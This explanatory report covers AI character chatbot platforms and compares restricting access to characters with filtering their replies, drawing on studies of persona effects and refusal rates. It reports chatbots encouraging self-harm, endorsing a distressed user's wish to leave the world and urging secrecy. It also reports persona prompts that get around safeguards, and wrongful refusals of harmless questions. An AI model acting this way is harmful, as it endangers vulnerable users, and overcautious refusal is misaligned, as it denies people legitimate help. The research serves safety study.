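# Restricting access to AI characters instead of filtering what they say

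## Characters, filters and access rules on a chatbot service

Many chatbot services let people talk to a character instead of a plain assistant. The character may be a figure from an anime series, a medieval king, a therapist or a boyfriend. A language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, plays each character by following instructions. Its persona, or character, is the name, personality, backstory and relationship to the user that it takes on.

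Some characters are unsuitable for some users, most obviously children. A service can address this with persona gating, output filtering or both. Persona gating limits which characters or kinds of character behaviour a given user can access. Output filtering checks each reply, whichever character produced it, and blocks or changes it if it breaks a rule.

Lawsuits brought the issue to public attention. *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters* (Magid, 2025) describes one from Florida, in which the family of a 14-year-old who died by suicide alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged him to harm himself. Companies have since restricted what minors can access, and in October 2026 the governor of New York signed a law that regulates even how a chatbot may talk to a child.

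### Where people meet characters

On a character platform, users create characters and publish them for others to talk to. Wei, Zhang and Tyson tested sixteen of these services in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* and note that a single one can hold hundreds of thousands of characters. Character.AI, the first on their list, had more than 100 million visits a month. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that the company was bankrupt by October 2026. Many examples in this subject still come from it because researchers, regulators and litigants examined it closely.

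A companion chatbot is designed to sustain a personal relationship with the user. Replika, the usual example, typically offers one persona, private to the user, so Wei and colleagues left it out of their study. General assistants such as ChatGPT or Meta AI offer help with anything, but a user can ask them to play a role.

These categories overlap, since people also use ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as companions, and lawmakers have drawn the line in different places. California's law defines a companion chatbot by its abilities. It must be "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship over several interactions, with exceptions for customer service and similar uses (LegiScan, *CA SB243*). New York's first companion law, from 2025, also refers to whether the chatbot remembers the user and starts conversations unprompted, which makes California's definition slightly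 broader, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The New York law of October 2026 largely drops the distinction. It covers any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, except customer-service bots, narrow work tools and companies' internal systems. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that the product doesn't have to be described as a companion.

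### One message, from sign-up to reply

Suppose a 15-year-old girl joins an AI character platform. She wants to tell a vampire character that school was awful and ask whether he missed her.

Before a user can write anything, the service forms some view of her age. This is called age assurance, and its methods range from a birth date she types in to behavioural estimates and identity documents. Some of these methods require nothing from the user. Koh (2026) reports in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, it arranged for registered users whom its system detects as under 18 to get teen accounts automatically. Wei and colleagues found that most character platforms also prompt new users to choose whether to hide adult characters. This setting is only a preference, so a 15-year-old can leave the adult characters switched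 on unless the service overrides her choice because of her age.

Then she chooses a character. The listing leads to a profile with a short description, some tags and a count of the character's chats. On most platforms, the profile does not show the full text that defines him. Persona gating acts at this point, before the conversation begins. If the vampire has a mature label, which marks him as adults-only, the service can leave him out of her listing and search results, and can refuse to open the chat if she follows a direct link. The decision depends on her account and his label, not on anything either of them might say.

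If the gate lets the user through, the service fetches the character card. This text defines the persona, and the model receives it before the conversation. On a character platform, another user has usually written it. Cards can be short. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a project that tests companion characters and trains a filter for them, used cards with three fields: a name, a description of who the character is and how it relates to the user, and a personality, covering temperament and speaking style.

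The model receives the card, the conversation so far and the new message, and writes the vampire's answer. None of this necessarily reveals that the girl is 15. In tests by Liao and colleagues, the model playing the character received only the card, the dialogue history and a fixed cue to respond. Those cards did tell the model something about the user, because the researchers had each one tailored to a simulated user's background and needs. A card on a character platform has to serve everyone who opens the chat, so it contains nothing about this girl. To make the model itself treat teenagers differently, a service has to add instructions or switch to another model. OpenAI has written separate principles for how ChatGPT should behave with users aged 13 to 17.

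Output filtering checks the chatbot's reply before the user sees it. The service may run a guard model, a separate model that reads the conversation and labels the reply safe or unsafe. The guard model that Liao and colleagues trained also assigns each unsafe reply to one of 13 categories. These include standard categories such as sexual content, hate speech and self-harm. They also cover relational harms, which work through the relationship that the chatbot simulates: manipulation, control, infidelity and disregard for the user. The term also includes encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot, which the paper mentions separately from those four. If the reply is labeled unsafe, the service can withhold it, replace it or have the model try again. Otherwise, the user sees the reply.

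When she writes back, the model and the output check run again. The gate normally runs only once per conversation, whereas a filter has to check every line.

### The comparison with film ratings

Film ratings work much like a mature label on a character. Under the Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), which govern the American system, a board of parents watches a film, votes, and gives it one of five ratings. Cinemas admit nobody aged 17 or under to a film with the strictest rating, NC-17. Someone likewise judges and labels a character beforehand, and the service compares the label with the user's age.

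A film ratings board issues a rating only after seeing the completed film, and nobody may use that rating for a different version. But a chatbot character has no completed version. Its card stays the same until its author edits it, while the model writes new lines in each conversation, partly in response to the user. Two teenagers who talk to the same vampire character therefore get different lines from each other and from the reviewer who labelled it.

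A character that starts out safe can turn unsafe later in a conversation. Liao and colleagues had one model simulate a user and another play the companion for seven exchanges. Of the conversations that turned unsafe, 83.58% had begun with a safe reply, and about 16% went wrong only at the sixth or seventh reply. A reviewer who tried each character for a single exchange would have missed most of these failures. The simulated users had instructions to press for a particular kind of harm, so ordinary chats may well go wrong less often, but late failures are still a problem for anyone who labels characters after a quick look.

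The film industry has also rejected the comparison, partly to protect its brand. In October 2025 Meta announced that the PG-13 rating would guide what teenagers see on Instagram, and the Motion Picture Association, which owns the PG-13 trademark, sent a cease-and-desist letter. The association's *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026) sets out the settlement, which requires Meta to use the term less and to state that the association does not rate anything on Instagram. The association also pointed out that its board watches every film from beginning to end and does not rate user-generated content. Most characters on a character platform are user-generated.

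### Some characters, all characters, or some behaviour

The narrowest access restriction blocks some characters and leaves the rest available. Character.AI's guidelines, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Community Guidelines*, describe a smaller set of characters for teenagers, along with stricter automatic checks on replies. Restricting characters this way works only as well as they are labelled.

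A service can also close all character chat to the users it wants to protect. Character.AI did this to under-18s, a change that Fortune (2025) reported in advance and that Australia's eSafety Commissioner dates to 25 November 2025. Meta planned to let parents block either single characters or all of them, while its general assistant stayed available. If all character chat is closed, nobody has to decide which characters are mature, but teenagers also lose harmless characters, such as a fictional baker they were practising French with.

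A service can also keep all its characters and remove certain behaviour from every one of them, such as claiming to love the user. A New York law of October 2026 takes this approach. From 1 January 2027, it forbids operators to provide "unsafe AI companion features" to minors or to anyone whose age they have not checked. *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists among these features flattery, encouragement to keep the conversations secret, and output that suggests the chatbot is human, feels human emotions or has a personal relationship with the user. The vampire character might remain in some form, but he could not tell the user that he had missed her.

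Restricting behaviour lies between gating and filtering. It resembles a gate because it depends on who the user is and the service sets it before the conversation starts, so an adult gets a character who professes love and a child gets one who does not. But a label on a card cannot guarantee that the character will follow the rule. The service can confirm that only by checking the replies, which is filtering. The New York law is similarly ambiguous. It calls the forbidden things "design features" but defines most of them by the outputs they generate. One exception is its ban on using personal or health information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. An operator can comply with most of that ban by switching off a memory function, without reading any replies.

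For a designer the difference is practical. An operator can verify that a character is missing from a teenager's catalogue by looking at the catalogue. To verify that no character ever implies affection, it has to sample conversations and judge them, and people will disagree about borderline lines. (Is "I'm glad you came back" a claim to human emotion?)

### Who counts as vulnerable

Most restrictions apply to minors, usually defined as users under 18. Age changes slowly and predictably, so a service can establish it once and keep using the result.

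Access rules are harder to design for people in crisis. Someone may sign up in good health and become suicidal eight months later, and the first sign may be a sentence typed to a character. New York's law, published by Public.Law as *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025), requires an AI companion to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what users of any age write, and to refer those users to crisis services. A check at sign-up cannot detect a crisis that begins later, so access restrictions can protect these people only if they can take effect in the middle of a conversation.

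Another group is people who are isolated or have come to depend on a chatbot. Magid describes a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that followed nearly a thousand ChatGPT users. Among a small subset of heavy users, more daily use went with more loneliness and emotional dependence. The correlation doesn't show whether use makes people lonely or lonely people use it more. Magid discloses running a non-profit that has taken money from Meta, Character.AI and OpenAI. Dependence complicates gating because it can develop through use, so there may be nothing to detect when an account opens. The groups also overlap, since a lonely 15-year-old in crisis belongs to all of them.

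### The case for gating

Unlike a single strict filter for everyone, gating lets adults keep the unpleasant characters that, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, fiction needs. It also acts before any harm has occurred and does not depend on catching a manipulative sentence that might look harmless by itself. But it protects people only if four premises hold, and the following sections test each one.

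1. Characters differ in risk. Wei and colleagues measured each character's unsafe response rate, the share of test questions that receive a reply judged unsafe, and on all sixteen platforms it varied by more than chance would produce. Evidence on users in crisis is less encouraging. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) covers tests with simulated suicidal users on Replika and on three Character.AI characters: a bully, a friend and a therapist. Once the simulated user had reached the stage of planning suicide, at least 70% of trials in every pairing contained five or more red flags. With ten trials per pairing the percentages are rough, but moving such a user from the bully to the friend would not have gained much.

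2. The service can identify the risky characters in advance. Wei and colleagues trained a model that picks out less safe characters with an F1 score of 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. The labels that platforms already use mark adult content, and a character can be manipulative without being sexual.

3. The service can identify the users it means to protect. This is easier for a 15-year-old than for an adult whose life is coming apart.

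4. The restriction holds. The term for its failure is leakage: protected users meet the harm that the restriction was meant to keep from them, by any route. A teenager might write her own vampire, or ask a general assistant to be him.

Weaknesses in these premises compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labels cover 80% of the harm, an age check catches 80% of minors, and 80% of those minors stay inside the restriction. If the three shares are independent, the gate prevents 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the harm. Closing all character chat raises the first share to 100% and the harm prevented to 64%, provided it does not also lead more teenagers to look for a way around the restriction.

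## How playing a character changes what a model says

Suppose a vampire character tells a 15-year-old girl that her friends don't understand her and that she should keep her chats with him secret. He may say this because his character card describes him as possessive, or because the underlying model flatters people and takes their side whichever character it plays. The girl may also have steered the conversation there herself, by complaining about her friends for an hour and asking him to agree.

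If a vampire character sends a teenager a harmful reply, the remedy depends on what caused it. If the cause is the character card, hiding the vampire from teenagers will help. If it is the model, a fictional baker she can still talk to may write much the same thing, and the service needs a better model. If her own messages led to the reply, similar messages could get it from other characters, and the service has to monitor the conversation. Wei and colleagues found that characters on real platforms differ in risk, but their finding does not separate these causes. An experiment can separate them by changing the character, the model or the user's messages while holding the other two fixed.

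### What the card adds

A language model writes a reply one word at a time by calculating which word is likely to come next, given all the text so far. The card stands at the start of that text, so it influences every word of every reply. The card doesn't change the model itself, and the same network would write the baker's lines if it received the baker's card.

A model plays a character even without a card. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Assistant Axis* that developers first train a model to predict text of all kinds, which lets it write as many different characters. The developers then train it to write as one of them, a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. With a card, the model writes as a different character, and the worry is that it loses some of the assistant's caution.

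Early results supported this worry. Deshpande and colleagues reported in *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) that assigning ChatGPT a persona could make its output up to six times as toxic. The study is now mainly of historical interest because that version of ChatGPT is long out of date.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, measured how a persona changes the behaviour of recent models. They took 40 stories and scripts, stopped each one partway through, and had each of six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the main characters from that point. Whenever a character made a consequential choice, the researchers also generated that choice without the persona, keeping only the character's name, location and factual memories. A judge model rated both actions on a five-step scale: yielding, holding, pressing, opposing, and crossing a line by means such as force, threats or deception.

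The paper treats each choice as the product of two factors:

P(action | card, story so far) ∝ q(action) × w(action)

Here q is how strongly the persona calls for the action, and w is the model's tendency to produce it regardless of persona. Because the factors multiply, a violent card has little effect on a model with a very low tendency to write violence.

In about three quarters of the choices, the model did something the persona allowed even without being given the persona. Adding the persona changed the action to one that fit it in 16% to 18% of choices for five of the models, and in 7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The change usually made the action bolder. Where the persona called for crossing a line, characters crossed it 80% of the time with the persona and 66% of the time without it. The persona therefore added 14 percentage points, and the model and the situation in the story accounted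 for the rest.

The same experiment gave every model identical stories and cards, so it also shows how much the behavior depends on the model. GPT-5.5 crossed a line at 64% of the points where the persona called for it, and the other five models did so at 79% to 87%. A service that replaces its underlying model can therefore change how all its characters behave without editing their cards.

Zhang and colleagues also interviewed the characters during the stories. The answers matched the cards closely throughout, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100. But a character's interview score on its traits did not predict how often its persona changed its actions. According to her card, one character put her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she affirmed this in every interview. When the card then called for force, she chose a more cautious action, as the model had without the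 card. A reviewer who asks a character about its values may therefore learn little about what it will do.

These stories had no human user, so a user's steering could not affect the comparison. But this also means the study shows how characters treat each other in a plot, which may differ from how a companion treats a lonely person.

### What role-play training adds

A developer can also fine-tune a model for a role, which changes the model itself by training it further on examples of how the character talks. According to *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), commercial platforms such as Character.AI build characters through prompts, because fine-tuning takes too much data and computing power for characters that users create quickly. Fine-tuning is more practical for a company that offers a few characters of its own.

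Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned 95 copies of a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each to play a different role. They gave every copy a standard set of 520 harmful requests. The copies refused 74.78% of them on average, down from 98.46% for the original model.

Refusal rates varied widely between characters. The copy trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer from the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The Stephen Hawking copy refused 88.9% and the Queen Catherine copy 94%. All the copies started from the same model and went through the same procedure, so the differences come from the roles and their training examples. This strongly supports the premise that characters differ in risk, at least when a developer builds the character into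 the model.

But even the Hawking copy refused less often than the original, and a villainous role can hardly explain that. Earlier work cited in the paper found that fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken a model's safety training.

Zhao and colleagues trained three models on the same ten roles to see how much the results depend on the starting model. They averaged each model's refusals over three sets of harmful requests.

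| Starting model | Refusals before | Refusals after ordinary role training | Refusals after safety-aware role training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.06% | 72.97% | 87.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.31% | 81.31% | 91.98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.10% | 91.44% | 95.15% |

The roles were identical in each row, yet Llama lost 22 points and Gemma only 7.

The last column shows the results of the researchers' remedy. They gave one copy of the model the role's profile and another the profile plus unsafe instructions, then checked which copy was more likely to produce each training example. If it was the copy with unsafe instructions, they added a penalty during training to keep the model close to its original behaviour on that example. This applied to about 40% of Freddy Krueger's examples and about 20% of Hawking's. Role-play scores were about the same as with ordinary training, so much of the loss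 in safety was avoidable.

These were small models, and newer ones may be less affected by playing a character. The tests also counted refusals of dangerous requests, so they would not detect a character that refuses every such request but still tells a teenager to keep their relationship secret.

### What changes inside the model

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that some character traits correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a way to find these directions, which they called persona vectors.

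The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) outlines the method. It starts from a plain description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. Researchers collect the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it does not, average each group, and subtract one average from the other:

v = average with the trait − average without it

The resulting vector, v, can be used to measure the trait, which is more strongly present the further the activations lie along v. Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Chen and colleagues used these vectors to detect changes in character caused by fine-tuning.

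Lu and colleagues extended the idea from single traits to whole characters. They had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. Another model discarded the answers in which the model was not really playing the role. The researchers then averaged the activations for the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.

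The researchers then looked for the direction along which these vectors differed most, which was almost the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay towards one end, and bards, ghosts and sea monsters towards the other. The default assistant lay near the very end of the consultants' side. The team defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activations minus the average across all the roles. Anthropic closely associates the assistant's end with helpful, professional human archetypes.

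Moving the activations along the axis changed the replies. When Qwen was asked to be an economist and then asked where it came from, it normally answered that it was a language model developed in China. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant's end of the axis, it said it was born in São Paulo. A stronger push often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

In another test, the researchers had a model take on a role, answer an unrelated question and then respond to a harmful one. The further the first answer lay from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often a harmful answer followed, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Correlations of that size account for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation, so a lot still depends on the particular role. An angel and a demon lay about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures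 how unlike the assistant a character is, so a service could not use it alone to judge how dangerous the character is.

To limit the damage, Lu and colleagues put a floor under the activations:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is now the Assistant Axis, h·v measures how far h lies towards the assistant's end, and τ is the floor. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If h·v is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If h·v is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v to h, which raises h·v to 5. The researchers call this activation capping. They applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

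The researchers tested capping on prompts that use a persona to get around a model's safeguards. Role-play can weaken refusals considerably. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a persona. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% and did not reduce overall scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

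Character platforms may worry that a floor designed to keep a model close to its assistant character will make the other characters it plays dull. The benchmarks did not measure how convincingly the capped models played their roles. In one example, capped Qwen still accepted the role of a shady information broker but refused or redirected the unethical requests, which is roughly what a platform would want. Capping also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model from another developer may be unable to use it.

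*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* re-extracted trait vectors while models played different personas, and found that the direction for a given trait, such as assertiveness, changed with the persona. A gauge calibrated on the plain assistant may therefore work less well when the model plays the vampire, which is when a platform most needs it.

### What the user's messages add

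An experiment can isolate the user's influence by leaving out the character card and varying only the messages sent to the same model. Lu and colleagues did this with simulated users, who held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with each model in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk about personal problems, and philosophical discussion of AI.

The models stayed near the assistant's end of the axis in coding and writing conversations but drifted well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones, although nobody had asked them to play a character. This happened with all three models, regardless of which of three other models simulated the user. The content of a user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply lay on the axis. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved replies away from the assistant's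 end, while practical requests kept them near it.

In one of these conversations, a simulated user in distress told Llama about a growing attachment to it. Llama was cautious at first, then described the relationship as special, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Llama recognised the signs of serious distress and encouraged contact with other people. Hiding characters would not have prevented the original responses, because Llama had taken on the role of an intimate companion without a character card.

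A character's effects are harder to isolate among real users because they choose their characters. Deng and colleagues interviewed 16 adults who used role-play companions, then had 102 adults chat for a week on a platform modelled on Character.AI and surveyed them for the last time a week later. Every character ran on the same model, GPT-4.1, so differences between characters could not come from the model. But participants picked characters to suit themselves, and one interviewee described choosing a character to match a low mood. If unhappy people tend to choose romantic characters, those characters will be associated with unhappiness regardless of what they write.

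Conversations with AI mentors and supportive friends were associated with better short-term mood in all four groups of participants, from the healthiest to those with high levels of depression, loneliness and anxiety combined. In this last group, conversations with romantic companions were associated with slightly worse mood, but the result was not statistically significant by the usual threshold. Researchers would have to assign characters to participants at random to find out whether the characters caused these differences.

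The content results suggest that the users influenced what was flagged. An automatic moderation tool flagged about 24% of exchanges in the healthiest group, compared with 6% to 11% in the three more vulnerable groups. Most flags were for violence or harassment, and each exchange included the user's own message. One participant, for instance, was gleefully narrating a beheading in a fight scene. Flags also tended to begin some way into a day's chatting. Healthy users may simply have enjoyed more violent stories, and if so, the number of flagged lines is a poor measure of who is at risk.

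The study's most worrying finding needs replication. In a group of ten mildly distressed people, symptoms of depression fell during the week of chatting and rose again the following week. The paper reports the rise as significant (p = 0.04), but its test statistic of 1.05 would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.29.

### Long conversations and fixed labels

A mature label is reliable only if the character stays roughly as risky as it was when it was labelled. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested how characters change over very long conversations. They gave seven models, ranging from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, eight fictional personas, including Gaston, the vampire Lestat and the murderous computer HAL 9000. As a baseline, they also ran each model through the same conversations with no persona.

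The conversations ran for 102 rounds. In one kind, the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions. In the other, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from beginning to end, and inserted test questions. The safety test had 450 questions. Some were harmful, and others only sounded harmful, such as how to kill a Python script, which means to stop a computer program.

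At first, the personas answered more of the harmful questions than the baseline did and refused more of the harmless ones. When asked how to "snipe" a local politician, one model playing Michael Scott, the hapless manager from *The Office*, took the question to be about exposing the politician and answered it. The same model refused when it had no persona.

As the conversations went on, the personas refused more of the harmful questions and approached the baseline. Refusals of harmless questions rose in the interviews but fell in the conversations about everyday tasks. For example, after a full 102-round interview, Gemini playing the teenager Juno MacGuff refused to give Minnie Mouse's home address, while Gemini without a persona explained where she lives in the cartoons. By the final round, the personas' answers also had 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished them from the baseline's.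 Replies were measurably less in character by about the seventh round when the user asked for practical help, but in the interviews the decline became clear only near the end. Larger models stayed in character better, but the gaps remained significant even in Gemini. The researchers suggest that the card has less influence as the conversation gets longer.

Role-play can also make a model refuse harmless questions, which a count of harmful replies does not measure. How often this happens varies greatly with the model. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested a sample of the combinations of 16 open models, 15 personas, three tasks and nine wordings to compare the influence of each factor. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. When the task was to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B wrongly refused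 87% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B 0.1%. The personas were only brief demographic descriptions such as "a Muslim person", so a full character card might have a larger effect.

Characters faded over Luz de Araujo and colleagues' long conversations, yet Liao and colleagues found that many companion conversations turn unsafe only after several exchanges. The users' behaviour probably explains the difference. Liao and colleagues' simulated users pressed for a particular harm, while Luz de Araujo and colleagues' users chatted about favourite films or holiday plans and then asked a harmful question without any build-up. Lu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since practical requests kept their models close to the assistant character and emotional ones drew them away. Length by itself appears to move a character towards the model's default behaviour, but a user's messages can push the other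 way.

A label based on a few questions in a fresh chat may therefore overstate the risk for someone who spends 100 rounds asking the vampire for help with her homework, because by then she is talking to something close to the plain assistant. It may also understate the risk for someone who tells him every night that nobody else cares about her. Testing each character both in a fresh chat and after a long emotional one would give a better estimate, but the results would apply only to the model tested, so the service would need to repeat the tests if it changed the model.

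## Deciding which characters count as mature

A platform that wants to keep the vampire away from 15-year-olds has to give him a mature label, along with every other character that carries the same risk, and leave the French baker alone. This takes four steps:

1. Decide what the label should predict.
2. Choose the evidence: the creator's own tag, the text of the card, test conversations or reports from users.
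3. Set a threshold.
4. Relabel a character when its card or the model changes.

### What the label should predict

On platforms that have an adult mark, it means that users should expect sexual content. A service might also want to label characters that are likely to give dangerous answers, such as instructions for a fraud, or to cause relational harm. These labels would apply to different characters. For example, a pirate who threatens to kill the user may never write anything sexual, and a devoted boyfriend who refuses every question about fraud may still persuade a girl to stop seeing her friends.

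A service can label characters separately for each kind of harm and hide any labeled character from minors. Separate labels would also let adults avoid insults without avoiding romance. Wei and colleagues propose warnings that name the kinds of content a character tends to produce, and cite research suggesting that generic warnings may not reduce distress.

A test has to be able to prove the label's prediction wrong. "Unsuitable for teenagers" is too vague to test. A testable version would be that in at least one in ten 20-message chats with a simulated 15-year-old, the character writes something sexual or asks her to keep a secret from her parents.

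### What the catalogue contains

*A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) gives the best picture of what a platform has to label. Lee and Joseph collected about 3 million characters between July 2024 and January 2025 and analysed 2.1 million English greetings, the opening messages that creators write. At least a quarter of the characters came from fandoms, mostly anime, video games and other fictional worlds. The ten characters with the most chats included several from anime, "Alice the Bully", a "Billionaire CEO" and a "Psychologist".

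Romance was common, and the boyfriends and husbands ranged from supportive to abusive, although the most popular romantic theme was a shy crush at school. In a sample of greetings, annotators judged the user less powerful than the other characters 42.8% of the time and more powerful 16.8%. Many of these characters would therefore be hard to classify by subject alone, since a story about a domineering boyfriend can be ordinary romantic fiction.

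About 48,000 characters, 1.6% of the total, accounted for more than 80% of interactions. Reviewing each of them for ten minutes would take 8,000 hours, or about a year's work for four people. A large platform can afford that, so it doesn't have to rely on automatic labels for the characters that most users meet.

The remaining millions have to be classified automatically, but their cards contain little information. Only 33% of the characters had a long description, and only 4% had a definition, the field where a creator can describe a personality in detail.

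### What 3,200 characters answered

Wei and colleagues ran the largest test of how such characters behave. They chose the 100 most popular characters and 100 random ones from the default listing on each of 16 platforms. Their 5,000 questions were "attack enhanced" questions, which are harder for models to answer safely, from SALAD-Bench, a public question set covering 16 kinds of harm.

Each character received 50 questions, so the characters on each platform together answered the full set twice. The researchers started a new chat for each question and asked it twice in a row, because some characters open with a fixed line whatever the user writes. A guard model, MD-Judge, then rated the combined answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as unsafe. MD-Judge agreed with the researchers' verdicts on 85% of 500 sampled answers.

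On average, the platforms gave unsafe responses to 65.1% of questions, ranging from 39% for LoveScape to 80% for Joyland. Ten general models, which answered the same questions without playing a character, averaged 17.7%, and all stayed below 25%. They included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. The platforms did worst on security threats, manipulation and illegal activities, with median rates of around 80%. On unfair representation of social groups and on common misconceptions, the platforms were around 60% and the general models were close to zero.

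The result for adult content matters most for existing labels, because characters that were not supposed to produce such content still failed an average of 46% of the questions about it. A teenager who asks for sexual content can therefore often get it from a character without an adult mark. The questions were designed to be difficult, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary chats turn sexual.

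The adult mark still gave some information about safety. On all nine platforms that had both marked and unmarked characters, the marked ones had a higher unsafe response rate, and the difference was significant on five. The researchers had not counted adult answers against the marked characters, so the difference came from other kinds of harm.

To compare characters across platforms, the researchers subtracted each platform's average rate from the rate of each of its characters. The table shows the differences that the paper reports, in percentage points above or below the platform's average.

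| Feature of the character | Highest rates | Lowest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Sex worker, villain, criminal, adult-content creator: more than +15 | Doctor or nurse, teacher, office worker, police officer, noble |
| Relationship to the user | Enemy: +8.2; lover or paramour: +7.2 | Acquaintance: −4.7; friend: −4.2 |
| Personality | Cruel, vain, corrupt: about +13 | Humble, optimistic, diplomatic: about −10 |
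| Attitude to the user | Dislikes the user: +5 | Likes the user: −1.9 |
| Age | Other ages: about +0.3 | Child: −9.7 |

Popular characters had higher rates than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms. The difference was significant on eight and reached about 10 points. This strengthens the case for reviewing the most-used characters by hand. However, Wei and colleagues point out that stricter safety might make popular characters less appealing, which gives platforms a reason to be lenient with them.

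A character's race and the setting of its story made almost no difference. None of these correlations shows that a single trait causes unsafe answers, because creators often combine traits. Someone who describes a character as strong may also describe him as violent. For the same reason, adding the figures for "villain", "enemy" and "cruel" would not give the rate for a cruel villain who hates the user.

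### How much choosing a safer character gains

On a platform with an average unsafe response rate of 0.65, close to the average of the sixteen platforms, a typical cruel character scores about 0.65 + 0.13 = 0.78 and a typical humble one about 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55. A teenager who asked both characters the same questions would get about 30% fewer unsafe answers from the humble one. But 0.55 is still about three times the general models' average of 0.177.

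If the platform's average matched the general models' average, there would be about 73% fewer unsafe answers. The model would not account for all of that reduction, because the general models had no character to play and no platform instructions. Comparing platforms avoids this problem, since the models on all of them play characters. The gap was 41 points between Joyland and LoveScape and 23 points between a cruel and a humble character, although the two platforms may also differ in their characters and filters.

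The crisis tests in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* support the same conclusion. Three Character.AI characters running on the same model were each tested in 120 conversations. The share of conversations with five or more red flags was 92.5% for the therapist, 86.7% for the bully and 85.0% for the friend. These differences are too small to rank the three with confidence. The share was 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5.

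Grok 4.3, also a general assistant, had a rate of 82.5%, so moving users from characters to an assistant helps only if the assistant is good. If a platform has a weak model, better labels will keep teenagers away from the worst characters, but a better model would probably prevent more than twice as much harm.

### Predicting risk from the card

A platform can't hold long test conversations with millions of characters, so Wei and colleagues tried to predict the results from information platforms already have. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each character's name, tags, description and opening scene, then filled in a form. The form, described in the extended version of the paper, has entries for age, appearance, occupation, setting, relationship to the user and personality. For the vampire, the entries might be young adult, good-looking, mythical creature, lover and manipulative.

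The researchers turned every possible entry into a yes-or-no feature and added the character's popularity and whether it was marked as adult. They then trained six standard kinds of classifier to separate "unsafer" characters from "safer" ones. A character counted as unsafer if its unsafe response rate was at least one standard deviation above the mean, and as safer if its rate was below the mean. They left out the characters in between.

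They measured success with the F1 score, which combines two quantities:

precision = unsafer characters flagged ÷ all characters flagged

recall = unsafer characters flagged ÷ all unsafer characters

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The best classifier scored 0.81.

The researchers left out the middle group because either label would be acceptable for those characters, and counting every answer as correct would have inflated the score. But leaving them out also makes the classifier look more accurate than it would be on a real platform, which has to label characters near the boundary too, and those are the hardest to classify.

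Suppose a platform has 1,000 characters whose rates follow a bell curve. About 160 are unsafer, 500 are safer and 340 fall in between. If the classifier flags 130 of the unsafer characters and 30 of the safer ones, precision and recall are both 130 ÷ 160, and F1 is 0.81. If it also labels the middle group and flags 100 of them, those flags are false alarms by the original definition, so precision drops to 130 ÷ 260, or 0.5, and F1 drops to 0.62. The group sizes follow from the bell curve, but the flag counts are invented, so the real drop could be smaller or larger.

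"Safer" also means only safer than average. The mean is 0.65, so a character that answers 60% of the questions unsafely counts as safer. A parent who saw that word on a label would probably expect far fewer unsafe answers.

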